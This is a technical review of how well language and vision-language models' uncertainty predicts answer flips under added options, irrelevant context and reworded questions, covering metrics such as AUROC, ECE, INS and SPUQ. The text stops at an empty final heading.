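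The flip tests include only answers that were right to begin with, and a hospital wouldn't know which answers those are. Most of the models' answers were wrong, so a confident answer that wouldn't change if an option were added could easily be wrong.

### How uncertainty can forecast a flip without registering it

Baseline uncertainty depends on how close the other options are in probability to the chosen one, while uncertainty after the change depends on how close the remaining options are to one another. Removing the most probable option can leave one that is much more probable than the rest, in which case the model becomes more confident even though its answer is now wrong.

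Suppose B is the right answer to two questions, and replacing it with "none" leaves the logits of A, C and D unchanged. "None" has a logit of 1 in both questions. On question 1, B has a logit of 5, and A, C and D have 0. On question 2, B has 2.2, C has 2, and A and D have 0.

| Question | Confidence in B before | Answer after the replacement | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | None of the options (right) | 0.48 |
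| 2 | 0.49 | C (wrong) | 0.61 |

Baseline confidence correctly predicts which of the model's two answers will become wrong. On question 1, the model had almost ruled out A, C and D, so it chooses "none" once B is gone. On question 2, C was already a close second to B, so the model chooses C. After the change, however, the model is more confident in its wrong answer than in its right one. In a test with four questions like question 2 for every one like question 1, accuracy would fall from 100 to 20 per cent, while average confidence would fall only from 0.59 to 0.58.

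This example also reproduces the AUROCs below 0.5 that Fazla and colleagues found after the replacement. They didn't test the explanation, which would require comparing the probabilities of all the options before and after the replacement, but it agrees with earlier work on text. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that language models often choose the best available option without judging whether any of them is correct. Such a model need not become uncertain when the right option is removed, as long as one of the others still stands out.

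With "none" added, B remains available, so this explanation applies less directly. The answer flips only if the new option, or its effect on the other options' scores, overcomes B's margin. This is the usual relationship, in which smaller margins are easier to overcome, and it may be why baseline uncertainty predicted these flips better.

### What each change tests

Adding a "none of the options" answer is the better test of local instability. The image, the question and the right answer all stay the same, so a model that answered correctly should give the same answer.

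Replacing the right answer mainly tests whether a model can recognise that the answer is missing. A good model has to change its answer here, so the 60.0 per cent of right answers that Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost does not measure how often it flips under a harmless perturbation. The loss still matters for safety, because a real patient's condition may not be on the list, and a model that then confidently picks a wrong diagnosis is dangerous.

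The score on this test also depends on how readily a model chooses "none" for any reason. A model that always answered "none" would score 100 per cent once that option replaced the right answer, whatever the images showed. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that a language model with 52 billion parameters was biased against the option. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) found that accuracy on text questions fell from about 63.2 to 28.5 per cent when the option replaced the right answer. Models can also be biased towards it. On one set of mammograms, Nam and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B chose "none" for 62.8 per cent of questions about the cancer assessment category, although the right category was on the list, while MedGemma-4B never chose it.

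The replacement may also sometimes fail to make "none" the right answer. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a clinician checked 100 medical exam questions altered in the same way, and only 68 were kept in the final test as questions for which "none" was correct. Exam questions often ask for the best next step in treatment, and a second option may be acceptable. Questions about what an image shows should have this problem less often, but neighbouring grades of severity can be hard to tell apart, and Fazla and colleagues did not have clinicians verify their questions. Faulty answer keys could therefore account for some of the measured loss in accuracy.

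On the 68 checked questions, the loss varied greatly between models. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are trained to reason at length before answering, lost 8.8 and 16.2 points. The other four models lost between 26.5 and 38.2 points, even though Bedi and colleagues prompted all six to reason step by step. Fazla and colleagues asked for concise answers, so their results may exaggerate how badly a current reasoning model would do. Bedi and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, so their results don't show whether the reasoning models were less confident when they failed. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that overconfidence persists in two newer families of vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, and that neither larger models nor different prompts resolve it.

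### Images on which the models do badly

How well uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones also depended on the kind of image. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was most accurate on MRI scans, at 69.3 per cent, and its uncertainty was most informative there. It was least accurate, at 32 to 34 per cent, on histopathology (tissue under a microscope) and endoscopy (pictures from a camera inside the body), where its uncertainty was also least informative. Every measure of uncertainty had an AUROC below 0.60 on these images, and the ECE was around 40 points. For any one measure, AUROC differed more between MRI and histopathology than it did between the best and worst measures over the whole test.

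Across the eight kinds of image, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of at least 0.5 in 74 of the 96 combinations of model and measure. The correlation was weaker in the MedGemma and Molmo families, and it was negative (−0.50) for answer-token uncertainty in Molmo-7B. The link between accuracy and calibration was less regular. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the measure based on the entropy of response probabilities was worse calibrated on the kinds of image where the model was more accurate. Each correlation rests on only eight points, and Fazla and colleagues did not correct for having calculated so many.

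A low AUROC is partly unavoidable when a model is guessing. If luck decides which answers are right, no measure taken from the model can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A guessing model can still be well calibrated, because constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated, as in the simulation by Xia and colleagues. The high ECE on histopathology is therefore a more serious failing than the low AUROC. It means the model's confidence did not reflect how poorly it was doing.

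*Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can improve a medical model's calibration without making its confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. During training, the researchers blacked out images and swapped the wrong options for others, then rewarded the model for changing its confidence in line with its accuracy. On a hard set of medical questions, where MedGemma-4B was right only about 23 per cent of the time, training lowered the model's confidence and cut the ECE from 66 to 18 points, but the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones only moved from 0.49 to 0.51. On an easier set, where accuracy rose from 70.5 to 80.5 per cent during training, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

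## Language model answers that change when irrelevant text is added

Some of the flips that Fazla and colleagues counted may have come from random sampling rather than the added option. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) correct for this in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They put meaningless text in front of benchmark questions and measured how much each question's accuracy changed beyond what repeated sampling would produce. Average accuracy usually barely changed, but accuracy on some individual questions changed a great deal, and baseline uncertainty only modestly predicted which ones.

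### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues drew questions from four benchmarks: 500 each from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA (graduate-level science). For the irrelevant text, they made up 10,000 pseudo-words of three to eight random letters, such as "grfogdm", and combined them into ten contexts of about 10,000 tokens each. They put the context in the prompt as a separate message before the question.

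Each model answered every question 20 times without context and twice with each of the ten contexts. The models ran without step-by-step reasoning, or with as little as their settings allowed. Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that a model answers question $i$ correctly without context, and $s_{ij}$ the probability with context $j$. The average change over $M$ contexts is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

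Instability (INS) is the average size of these changes over $N$ questions, ignoring their sign:

$$\mathrm{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss among the tenth of questions that lose the most accuracy.

Both measures miss some instability. They depend only on correctness, so a switch from one wrong answer to another doesn't count. They also average over the contexts first, so opposite changes can cancel. If a model answers a question correctly half the time without context, every time with five of the contexts, and never with the other five, $\Delta_i$ is zero.

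### The sampling noise floor

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between repeated answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. An experimenter who collects only one answer with the irrelevant text and one without it would count prediction noise as instability.

Sampling twenty answers per condition reduces this noise but does not remove it. If the true accuracy on a question is 0.5 both with and without context, the two measured accuracies still differ by about 13 percentage points on average. INS includes that difference because it ignores the sign. WTD is affected even more, since the questions that seem to lose the most accuracy include those with unlucky samples.

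To estimate the size of this error, Zhang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which context has no effect. They redrew the answers for both conditions from the 20 answers given without context, calculated INS and WTD, and averaged each over 1,000 repetitions. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, these averages, the noise floor, were 2.2 per cent for INS and 10.6 per cent for WTD. Subtracting them from the measured values reduced INS from 4.6 to 2.4 per cent and WTD from 20.6 to 10.0 per cent.

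Subtracting the noise floor probably removes too much. When context lowers a question's accuracy by 50 points, sampling noise is as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it, so it adds almost nothing to the average. The method still subtracts that question's share of the floor. Zhang and colleagues also calculated WTD by using half of the answers to choose the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the loss. This gave a higher value than subtraction in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, including GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, where it gave 12.0 per cent.

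### How gains and losses cancel

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and always gives the same answer to a question within each condition.

| Without context | Right with context | Wrong with context |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76 | 4 |
| Wrong | 4 | 16 |

Accuracy is 80 per cent in both conditions, but eight answers changed, so INS is 8 per cent. The worst tenth of questions consists of the four that the model stopped answering correctly and six whose accuracy didn't fall, so WTD is 40 per cent.

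If gains add $G$ points to average accuracy and losses subtract $L$, accuracy changes by $G - L$ and INS equals $G + L$. GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 0.3 points with an adjusted INS of 2.4, which implies gains of about 1.35 points and losses of about 1.05. Its WTD, an average loss of 10 points on a tenth of the questions, lowers overall accuracy by 1 point, so nearly all the losses were in that tenth.

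The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, and the adjusted INS and WTD in per cent.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: change | INS | WTD | GPQA: change | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
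| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had almost the same accuracy on MMLU-Pro without context (81.2 and 80.2 per cent), but adding context lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on its worst questions far more than it lowered GPT-5.5's. One of GPT-5.4's worst questions asked for 22 / 2 + 9. In a sample without context, GPT-5.4 first chose the option 19, then calculated 20 and corrected itself. In a sample with context, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19.

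Gains and losses did not always cancel out. Gemini improved by 8.5 points on GPQA. DeepSeek's accuracy on SimpleQA fell by 5.9 points with an INS of 6.9, so almost all of its changes there were losses. Low accuracy can also produce a low INS. GPT-4.1 had an INS of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it answered 3.8 per cent of the questions correctly, so few correct answers could change to wrong ones.

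Gains and losses nearly balance, which is surprising because a random change should break a right answer more easily than it repairs a wrong one. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern after compressing language models, which perturbs the model instead of the input. They explain that wrong answers change more easily because the model prefers them to the next option by a smaller margin. In Llama 2 70B, the top option on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, led the second by 0.76 in probability when it was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. One compression method changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

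If a model started with 60 right answers out of 100, those rates would turn 3 right answers wrong and change about 5 wrong ones. The gains would match the losses only if more than half of the changed wrong answers became right, compared with one in three by chance. This is plausible if the right option is often the model's second choice. The same could happen when irrelevant text is added, though Zhang and colleagues don't report margins.

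The number of flips at a given average movement of the probabilities also depends on the text. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measures how far the output distributions of 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed configurations moved and how often the most probable token changed. For the same average movement, fewer tokens changed on a set of maths problems than on natural text, because a few tokens accounted for most of the movement on the maths problems.

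### Text, reasoning and training

Ordinary text had similar effects to pseudo-words. Zhang and colleagues found instability when they gave GPT-5.4 random tokens, random webpages, or a history of 20 other questions and its own answers to them. The question history caused the highest INS, perhaps because it most resembled the task. Questions that gained or lost accuracy with one kind of text tended weakly to do the same with another (the average correlation was 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA).

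Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had an effect. Longer contexts generally had a larger effect, though for GPT-5.5 the WTD stopped rising after 100 tokens. Length also affected which answers changed, so the effect of a short distraction on an answer was a poor guide to the effect of a long one. In GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000 tokens.

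Reasoning before answering reduced the instability. A prompt to think step by step cut GPT-4.1's INS on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 per cent and its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4. GPT-5.4 improved sharply when Zhang and colleagues switched it from no reasoning to a low reasoning setting, but raising the setting from medium to high did not lower its WTD further. The main results therefore probably overstate the effect for models that reason before they answer. Irrelevant text can also change how much a model reasons. At the highest setting, it reduced gpt-oss-120b's average reasoning from 2,041 to 1,631 tokens and increased GPT-5.4's from 486 to 536.

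Training can increase both accuracy and instability. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, both rose during pretraining. Fine-tuning on example answers then raised instability substantially but changed accuracy little. Post-training also raised instability (INS) from 3.7 to 6.3 per cent in Qwen3.5-9B and from 6.7 to 8.4 per cent in Gemma 4 12B.

These increases could have occurred without more answers flipping. For the open models, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability of the right option instead of sampling answers, and training that makes probabilities more extreme can enlarge changes in them. Suppose there are two options, and added context moves the right option's logit lead over the other from 1 to −1. Its probability then falls from 0.73 to 0.27. If all the logits are doubled, the answer flips just as before, but the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12. Counting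 how often the most probable option changed would show whether more answers flipped.

### Which questions change

The questions that gained or lost accuracy differed between models. Across pairs of models, the changes had an average correlation of 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Sampling noise can't explain this on MMLU-Pro, because the changes measured from two halves of the same model's answers had an average correlation of 0.73. The 50 questions harmed most for one model included about 8 of the 50 harmed most for another, compared with 5 expected by chance.

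These comparisons account for the direction of change, so two models could still be unstable on the same questions if one improved where the other got worse. Ambiguous wording didn't explain the changes in GPT-5.4 either. Three judge models flagged questions that were unclear or lacked necessary information, but the number of flags a question received was unrelated to the direction or size of the change.

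Sampling answers repeatedly without context is one way to measure a model's uncertainty, and the noise floor comes entirely from those samples. Any INS above the floor is therefore variation that sampling alone does not explain. For example, if a model gets a question right in all 20 answers without context but in only 5 of 20 with it, the question adds nothing to the floor and has a change of −0.75. However, the excess does not measure whether such confident answers change more or less often than uncertain ones.

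Zhang and colleagues tested this separately, apparently only for GPT-5.4. They measured baseline uncertainty as $s_{i0}(1-s_{i0})$, which is highest when a model gets a question right half the time, and compared it with the squared change in accuracy on all 1,690 questions. The rank correlation was 0.66 on a log-odds scale when they used the same answers to estimate both quantities. Much of this correlation is an artefact, because even if context had no effect, the expected squared difference between two accuracies based on 20 answers each would be $s_{i0}(1-s_{i0})/10$, which is proportional to the uncertainty.

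When the two estimates came from separate answers, the correlation fell to 0.21. Noise in the estimates would limit the measured correlation to about 0.43 even if the relationship were perfect, so the true correlation may be around 0.5. Uncertainty could help a user choose which answers to check, but it had almost no correlation with whether irrelevant text damaged or repaired them.

This measure of uncertainty also requires knowing the right answers. A model that divides its answers evenly among three wrong options scores zero, even though the entropy of its answers is high. The test therefore doesn't show how well entropy or disagreement between samples would identify the affected questions.

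*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the order of the answer options. A small gap in probability between the top two options was a strong sign that the answer would flip, with a median AUROC of 0.85. This also held among questions that the models got wrong in every order. An AUROC can't be compared directly with a rank correlation, but the result suggests that the relationship between uncertainty and instability could look stronger when the change to the prompt is smaller or the probability gap is measured directly.

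Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested the effect of earlier verdicts in a conversation. Twelve models gave yes-or-no judgements on code, comments and meals, either alone or after a series of unrelated judgements. The entropy of ten baseline answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the size of the shift, but the same baseline answers enter both quantities, which inflates the figure. The average shift was 13.5 percentage points in the most uncertain cases and 4.1 where all ten baseline answers agreed. (Temkit reads the overall shift as a move towards "no", which conflicts with the paper's definition of its score, so only the sizes are usable here.)

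Cases with ten identical baseline answers shifted less on average, but they made up 88 per cent of the total and so accounted for about 72 per cent of the net shift. Checking only the uncertain cases would therefore have missed most of the shift. Some models may have been less certain in these cases than they seemed, since a model with a 0.9 probability of giving an answer will give it ten times in a row 35 per cent of the time.

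Comparing whole models by their uncertainty can be misleading too. Of the eight models Zhang and colleagues tested on GPQA, Mistral-Large-3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the lowest noise floors, meaning their accuracy varied least under repeated sampling. They also had the highest INS, even before the noise floor was subtracted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and gpt-oss-120b had the highest floors and the lowest INS. Answer probabilities closer to 0 or 1 could produce this pattern, because they make repeated answers more consistent but also make accuracy change more when the preferred option changes.

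Zhang and colleagues did not measure uncertainty after adding context, so their results don't show whether it rose when accuracy fell. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) gives one reason to doubt that it would. Rodionov and colleagues showed models the same partial reasoning with and without irrelevant context and asked for a confidence score. On average, the models stated higher confidence with the irrelevant context.

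## Uncertainty measured by rewording the question

The earlier experiments measured uncertainty and instability separately, then compared them. Some methods instead ask a model the same question in several wordings and treat disagreement between the answers as uncertainty. This score can't show that uncertainty predicts instability, because it already measures instability. It is useful only if it separates right answers from wrong ones better than sampling a single prompt repeatedly does.

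### Variation within and between wordings

Suppose a model always answers A to two paraphrases of a question and always answers B to two others. Resampling any one of the four prompts shows no uncertainty. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the average over the four paraphrases is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, the largest possible with two answers.

The law of total variance splits this figure into two parts. If $Y$ is the coded answer to question $x$ and $\theta$ is the wording, then

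$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x, \theta)\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, \theta]\bigr)$$

The first term is the average variation within a wording, and the second is the variation of the average answer between wordings. Three models can have the same total for different reasons:

| Probability of A on each paraphrase | Within wordings | Between wordings | Total |
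|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Resampling one prompt shows all the variation in the third row and none in the first. Separating variation within a wording from variation between wordings requires several answers per wording, because one answer to each paraphrase could produce two As and two Bs in any of the rows.

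Researchers who use this split usually call the variation between wordings epistemic and the variation within each wording aleatoric. These labels are approximate, because a model that has no information about a question may answer at random however the question is worded, as in the third row. All of its variation would then count as aleatoric, even though more training could remove it.

### SPUQ

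Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, proposed an early version of this method for language models. They send a model the original question and $k$ altered versions, then compare the answers. ChatGPT writes all the paraphrases in response to a single request. The alterations can also be extra punctuation, a different system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or a higher temperature. The confidence score is

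$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

where $s(y_0, y_i)$ is the similarity between the original answer and the answer to version $i$. The weight $w_i$ is the similarity between the two questions, so a loose paraphrase counts for less.

In one example, GPT-3 wrongly answered "No", with a probability of 92 per cent, when asked whether Jay-Z would reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. It answered "Yes" to two of four paraphrases and "No" to the other two, with probabilities between 83 and 97 per cent. Half the answers match the original, which gives a confidence of 0.50. If the remaining probability in each case belongs to the opposite answer, the total variance is 0.24, of which 0.17 comes from differences between wordings and 0.07 from uncertainty within each wording. A variant of SPUQ that averages the model's confidence over all the wordings would give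 0.92 here and fail to detect that the answer changes with the wording, because the model was confident in both answers.

SPUQ halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on average across five models and four question-answering datasets. The improvement levelled off at about five altered versions. Gao and colleagues adjusted the temperature as well as the wording, choosing the settings that gave the lowest ECE on 30 development questions. For GPT-4 on one dataset, these settings raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 or 2.0. A higher temperature makes answers disagree more often, which can reduce an overconfident model's ECE without making the score any better at identifying errors.

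Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, retested SPUQ on newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They ran SPUQ on the original question and four rewrites, and gave the resampling methods five answers to the unchanged question. The table gives each method's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, averaged over four models. SelfCheckGPT measures how well the sampled answers support the model's main answer.

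| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUQ | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.728 | 0.776 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.782 | 0.803 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.761 |

SPUQ did best on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where its advantage over SelfCheckGPT came entirely from DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. It did worst on CoQA, a set of conversations about passages. Questions in a conversation often depend on earlier ones, so rewording them may change their meaning more easily, though Wang and Zhang did not test this explanation. The average ECE was 14.5 points for SPUQ, 15.1 for SelfCheckGPT and 15.6 for semantic entropy, so Wang and Zhang did not reproduce the halving that Gao and colleagues reported.

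### Several answers to each wording

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected several answers to each wording of a question, so they could separate variation among answers to the same wording from variation between wordings. They argue that a model that has learned what questions mean should give the same distribution of answers to every wording. They turned "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" into versions such as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" and pooled the answers, weighting each wording equally.

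Free-text answers can't be coded as 0 or 1, so Cox and colleagues represent each answer as a vector that reflects how closely it agrees in meaning with the others. The total uncertainty $U_t$ is the sum of the variances of the vectors' coordinates. The law of total variance holds for each coordinate, so the total still splits into variance within wordings, $U_a$, and variance between wordings, $U_e$. Two answers with similar meanings add less to the total than two unrelated ones, whereas semantic entropy treats any two answers as either the same or different.

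They tested GPT-3.5, the Llama 2 7B base model, and the chat model made from it by further training. Each model answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions (NQ), another set of factual questions. The table shows how well total uncertainty identifies wrong answers, measured by AUROC, when 12 answers per question are split among different numbers of wordings.

| Wordings × answers | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, NQ | Base, TriviaQA | Base, NQ | Chat, TriviaQA | Chat, NQ |
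|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 | 0.875 | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.681 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 | 0.878 | 0.783 | 0.818 | 0.711 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 | 0.881 | 0.781 | 0.828 | 0.716 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 | 0.881 | 0.779 | 0.825 | 0.729 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 | 0.881 | 0.779 | 0.836 | 0.731 |

Using six wordings instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05 for GPT-3.5 and the chat model, but hardly changed it for the base model. Cox and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration, although AUROC measures only how well the score ranks answers. In a separate comparison on GPT-3.5, adding extra tokens and changing the system message also helped, but less than paraphrasing. Raising the temperature improved the AUROC but reduced accuracy, whereas rewording did not reduce accuracy.

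Disagreement between wordings accounts for surprisingly little of the gain. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA with four wordings, the uncertainty within wordings, which leaves out this disagreement, had an AUROC of 0.869 by itself. That is close to the 0.874 of the total uncertainty and well above the 0.835 from a single wording. Averaging over four wordings probably helps because a single wording sometimes happens to produce unusually consistent answers, and the average depends less on such accidents.

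Cox and colleagues also calculate what share of the uncertainty comes from wording:

$$\rho = \frac{U_e + \epsilon}{U_t + 2\epsilon}$$

with $\epsilon = 0.0001$ to avoid dividing by zero. Even if wording had no effect, the average answer would differ between wordings by chance, so they use a baseline of one divided by the number of answers per wording. With two wordings and six answers each, the baseline is 16.7 per cent. On TriviaQA, the ratio was 34.0 per cent for the base model and 38.0 per cent for the chat model, from which they conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording.

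The formula could produce this difference. When all 12 answers to a question agree, both variances are zero and the ratio is set to 50 per cent, so a stable question counts as highly sensitive. Suppose that wording had no effect, and that all the answers agreed on 52 per cent of questions in the base model and 64 per cent in the chat model. The average ratios would then be 34 and 38 per cent, the same as the published values. With three wordings and four answers each, the same assumptions give 38 and 41 per cent, close to the published 38.0 and 40.7. With six wordings and two answers each, the baseline is also 50 per cent, so unanimous questions no longer raise the average above it. The two models' ratios are then almost equal, at 52.8 and 53.5 per cent. The chat model's larger gain in AUROC is better evidence that it is more sensitive to wording.

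### Resampling an unchanged prompt

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) asked each question five times without rewording it and took the entropy of the answers. They call this "answer instability", but it measures baseline uncertainty. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 arithmetic problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits.

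The AUROC for identifying wrong answers ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet. By task, it was 0.680 for arithmetic, 0.656 for multiple choice and 0.963 for constraints. The constraint result provides little information about uncertainty, because the "answer" was whether the response passed a check of the constraint, and that check already shows whether the response is correct.

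The majority answer was wrong in 61 of the 99 cases with any disagreement among the five answers (61.6 per cent), compared with 40 of the 421 cases without it (9.5 per cent). Withholding the answer whenever there was disagreement raised accuracy from 80.6 to 90.5 per cent and left 81 per cent of the prompts answered. But the 40 unanimous mistakes made up two-fifths of all errors. Rewording might have exposed some of them, as it did with the question about Jay-Z, but Arana and colleagues did not test this.

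### Instability after model editing

Model editing replaces a fact in a language model without full retraining, often by changing some of its weights directly. Standard tests check whether the model gives the new fact and whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. In *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SPUQ to measure how much uncertainty grew after an edit. Uncertainty rose consistently across several models, datasets and editing methods, revealing conflicts that the standard tests missed. For example, an edited model might give the new fact when asked directly but return to the old one when the question is reworded.

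Gu and colleagues also argue mathematically that a common type of edit, which calculates the weight change by least squares, cannot generally avoid disturbing unrelated activity inside the model. The damage accumulates with further edits. Rewording works well in their experiments because they compare the same model before and after editing, so any fault in the paraphrases affects both measurements if the paraphrases are the same. But higher uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean more errors, and it may be justified when the new fact conflicts with related knowledge in the model.

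### Confidence and robustness to wording

If confident answers rarely changed with the wording, rewording would add little to an ordinary confidence score. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, report evidence for this view. They tested eight models on four datasets with 12 handwritten prompt templates, always taking the most probable token so that sampling could not affect the answers. Their PromptSensiScore compares every pair of prompts for a question:

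$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |Y(p_i) - Y(p_j)|}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

$Y(p_i)$ is 1 if the answer to prompt $i$ is correct and 0 if not, and the full score is the average of $S$ over all questions. If a model is right on 6 of 12 prompts, 36 of the 66 pairs differ in correctness and $S$ is 0.55. Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model highly robust if its full score is under 0.1. $S$ is a rescaled variance of correctness across wordings. In the opening example with four paraphrases, if A is correct, $S$ is 0.67, which is 8/3 times the variance of 0.25. Like INS, $S$ doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another.

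Zhuo and colleagues found that higher confidence went with greater robustness and concluded that prompt sensitivity essentially reflects a lack of confidence. Their summary gives the direction of this relationship but no coefficient, so readers can't tell from it how many confident answers were fragile. They measured confidence by the probability of the correct answer, which a user would not know. A model that confidently gives the same wrong answer to all 12 prompts has a low probability for the correct answer but a sensitivity of zero.

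Part of the relationship may also follow from arithmetic alone. If the probability of the correct answer averages 0.95 over the 12 prompts, the shortfalls from 1 add up to 0.6. A wrong answer needs a shortfall of at least 0.5, so the model can answer at most one prompt wrongly. High average confidence in the correct answer thus guarantees robustness, but it can't show whether confidence on one prompt predicts the model's answers on the others.

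Liu and Chu later compared PromptSensiScore with their Taylor bound, not with confidence. In the closest recent test, on GPT-5.4 with irrelevant text, baseline uncertainty only modestly predicted which questions changed. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) points out that ProSA did not use sensitivity to estimate uncertainty or decide which answers to withhold. Zhuo and colleagues' findings are compatible with SPUQ if confident answers are usually stable but sometimes fragile, as in the Jay-Z example. The findings are harder to reconcile with the claim that sensitivity is just low confidence.

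### Bad paraphrases, cost and consistent errors

A paraphrase that changes a question's meaning can make a reliable model look uncertain. Suppose a model correctly answers "Yes" to a question and to three faithful paraphrases. A fourth paraphrase accidentally swaps two names, so the right answer becomes "No", and the model gives that answer. Its unweighted SPUQ confidence falls to 0.75 even though all five answers are correct.

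Weighting by similarity doesn't reliably solve this. ROUGE-L, the overlap measure that worked best for Gao and colleagues, depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Swapping the names in the question about Jay-Z gives an overlap with the original of about 0.70, while one of their faithful paraphrases ("Is it likely that Jay-Z will turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar does?") scores only about 0.45, so the swapped question would get the larger weight.

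Checking the paraphrases separately is a better solution. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 prompts under detailed instructions to preserve their content. Two other models then independently compared each version with the original, and 262 prompts remained. At that 8 per cent rejection rate, a set of five paraphrases has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one bad one, so unchecked paraphrases could have caused many false warnings. People can also check paraphrases. For a separate test on open-ended questions, Zhuo and colleagues corrected model-written rewrites by hand and had people rate how similar they were to the originals.

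The results also depend on who or what writes the paraphrases. Changing one or two words will reveal less instability than restructuring every sentence, and neither approach can be assumed to match the true distribution of wordings. Cox and colleagues give every wording equal weight, but users may phrase a question in one way far more often than in any other. Comparisons between models are still fair if every model gets the same checked paraphrases, but the absolute level of uncertainty applies only to that set.

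Rewording also takes more computation than token probabilities, which need only one answer. SPUQ with five paraphrases requires six answers and a request to write the paraphrases. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2023) acknowledges that its method, which penalises sensitive outputs while a model generates text, also needs extra computation. Gao and colleagues reply that the calls can run in parallel, which limits the delay but not the total computation. Rewording can, however, need fewer answers than resampling. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, Cox and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.849 from six answers to six wordings and 0.835 from 12 answers to one wording.

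Rewording cannot detect an error that appears in every version of the answer. If GPT-3 had answered "No" to all four paraphrases about Jay-Z, SPUQ would have assigned that wrong answer a confidence of 1. Detecting such errors requires information from outside the model. Wang and Zhang describe earlier work that found it useful to compare a model's answer with a second model's, even when the second model was weaker.

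### When confidence changes but the answer doesn't

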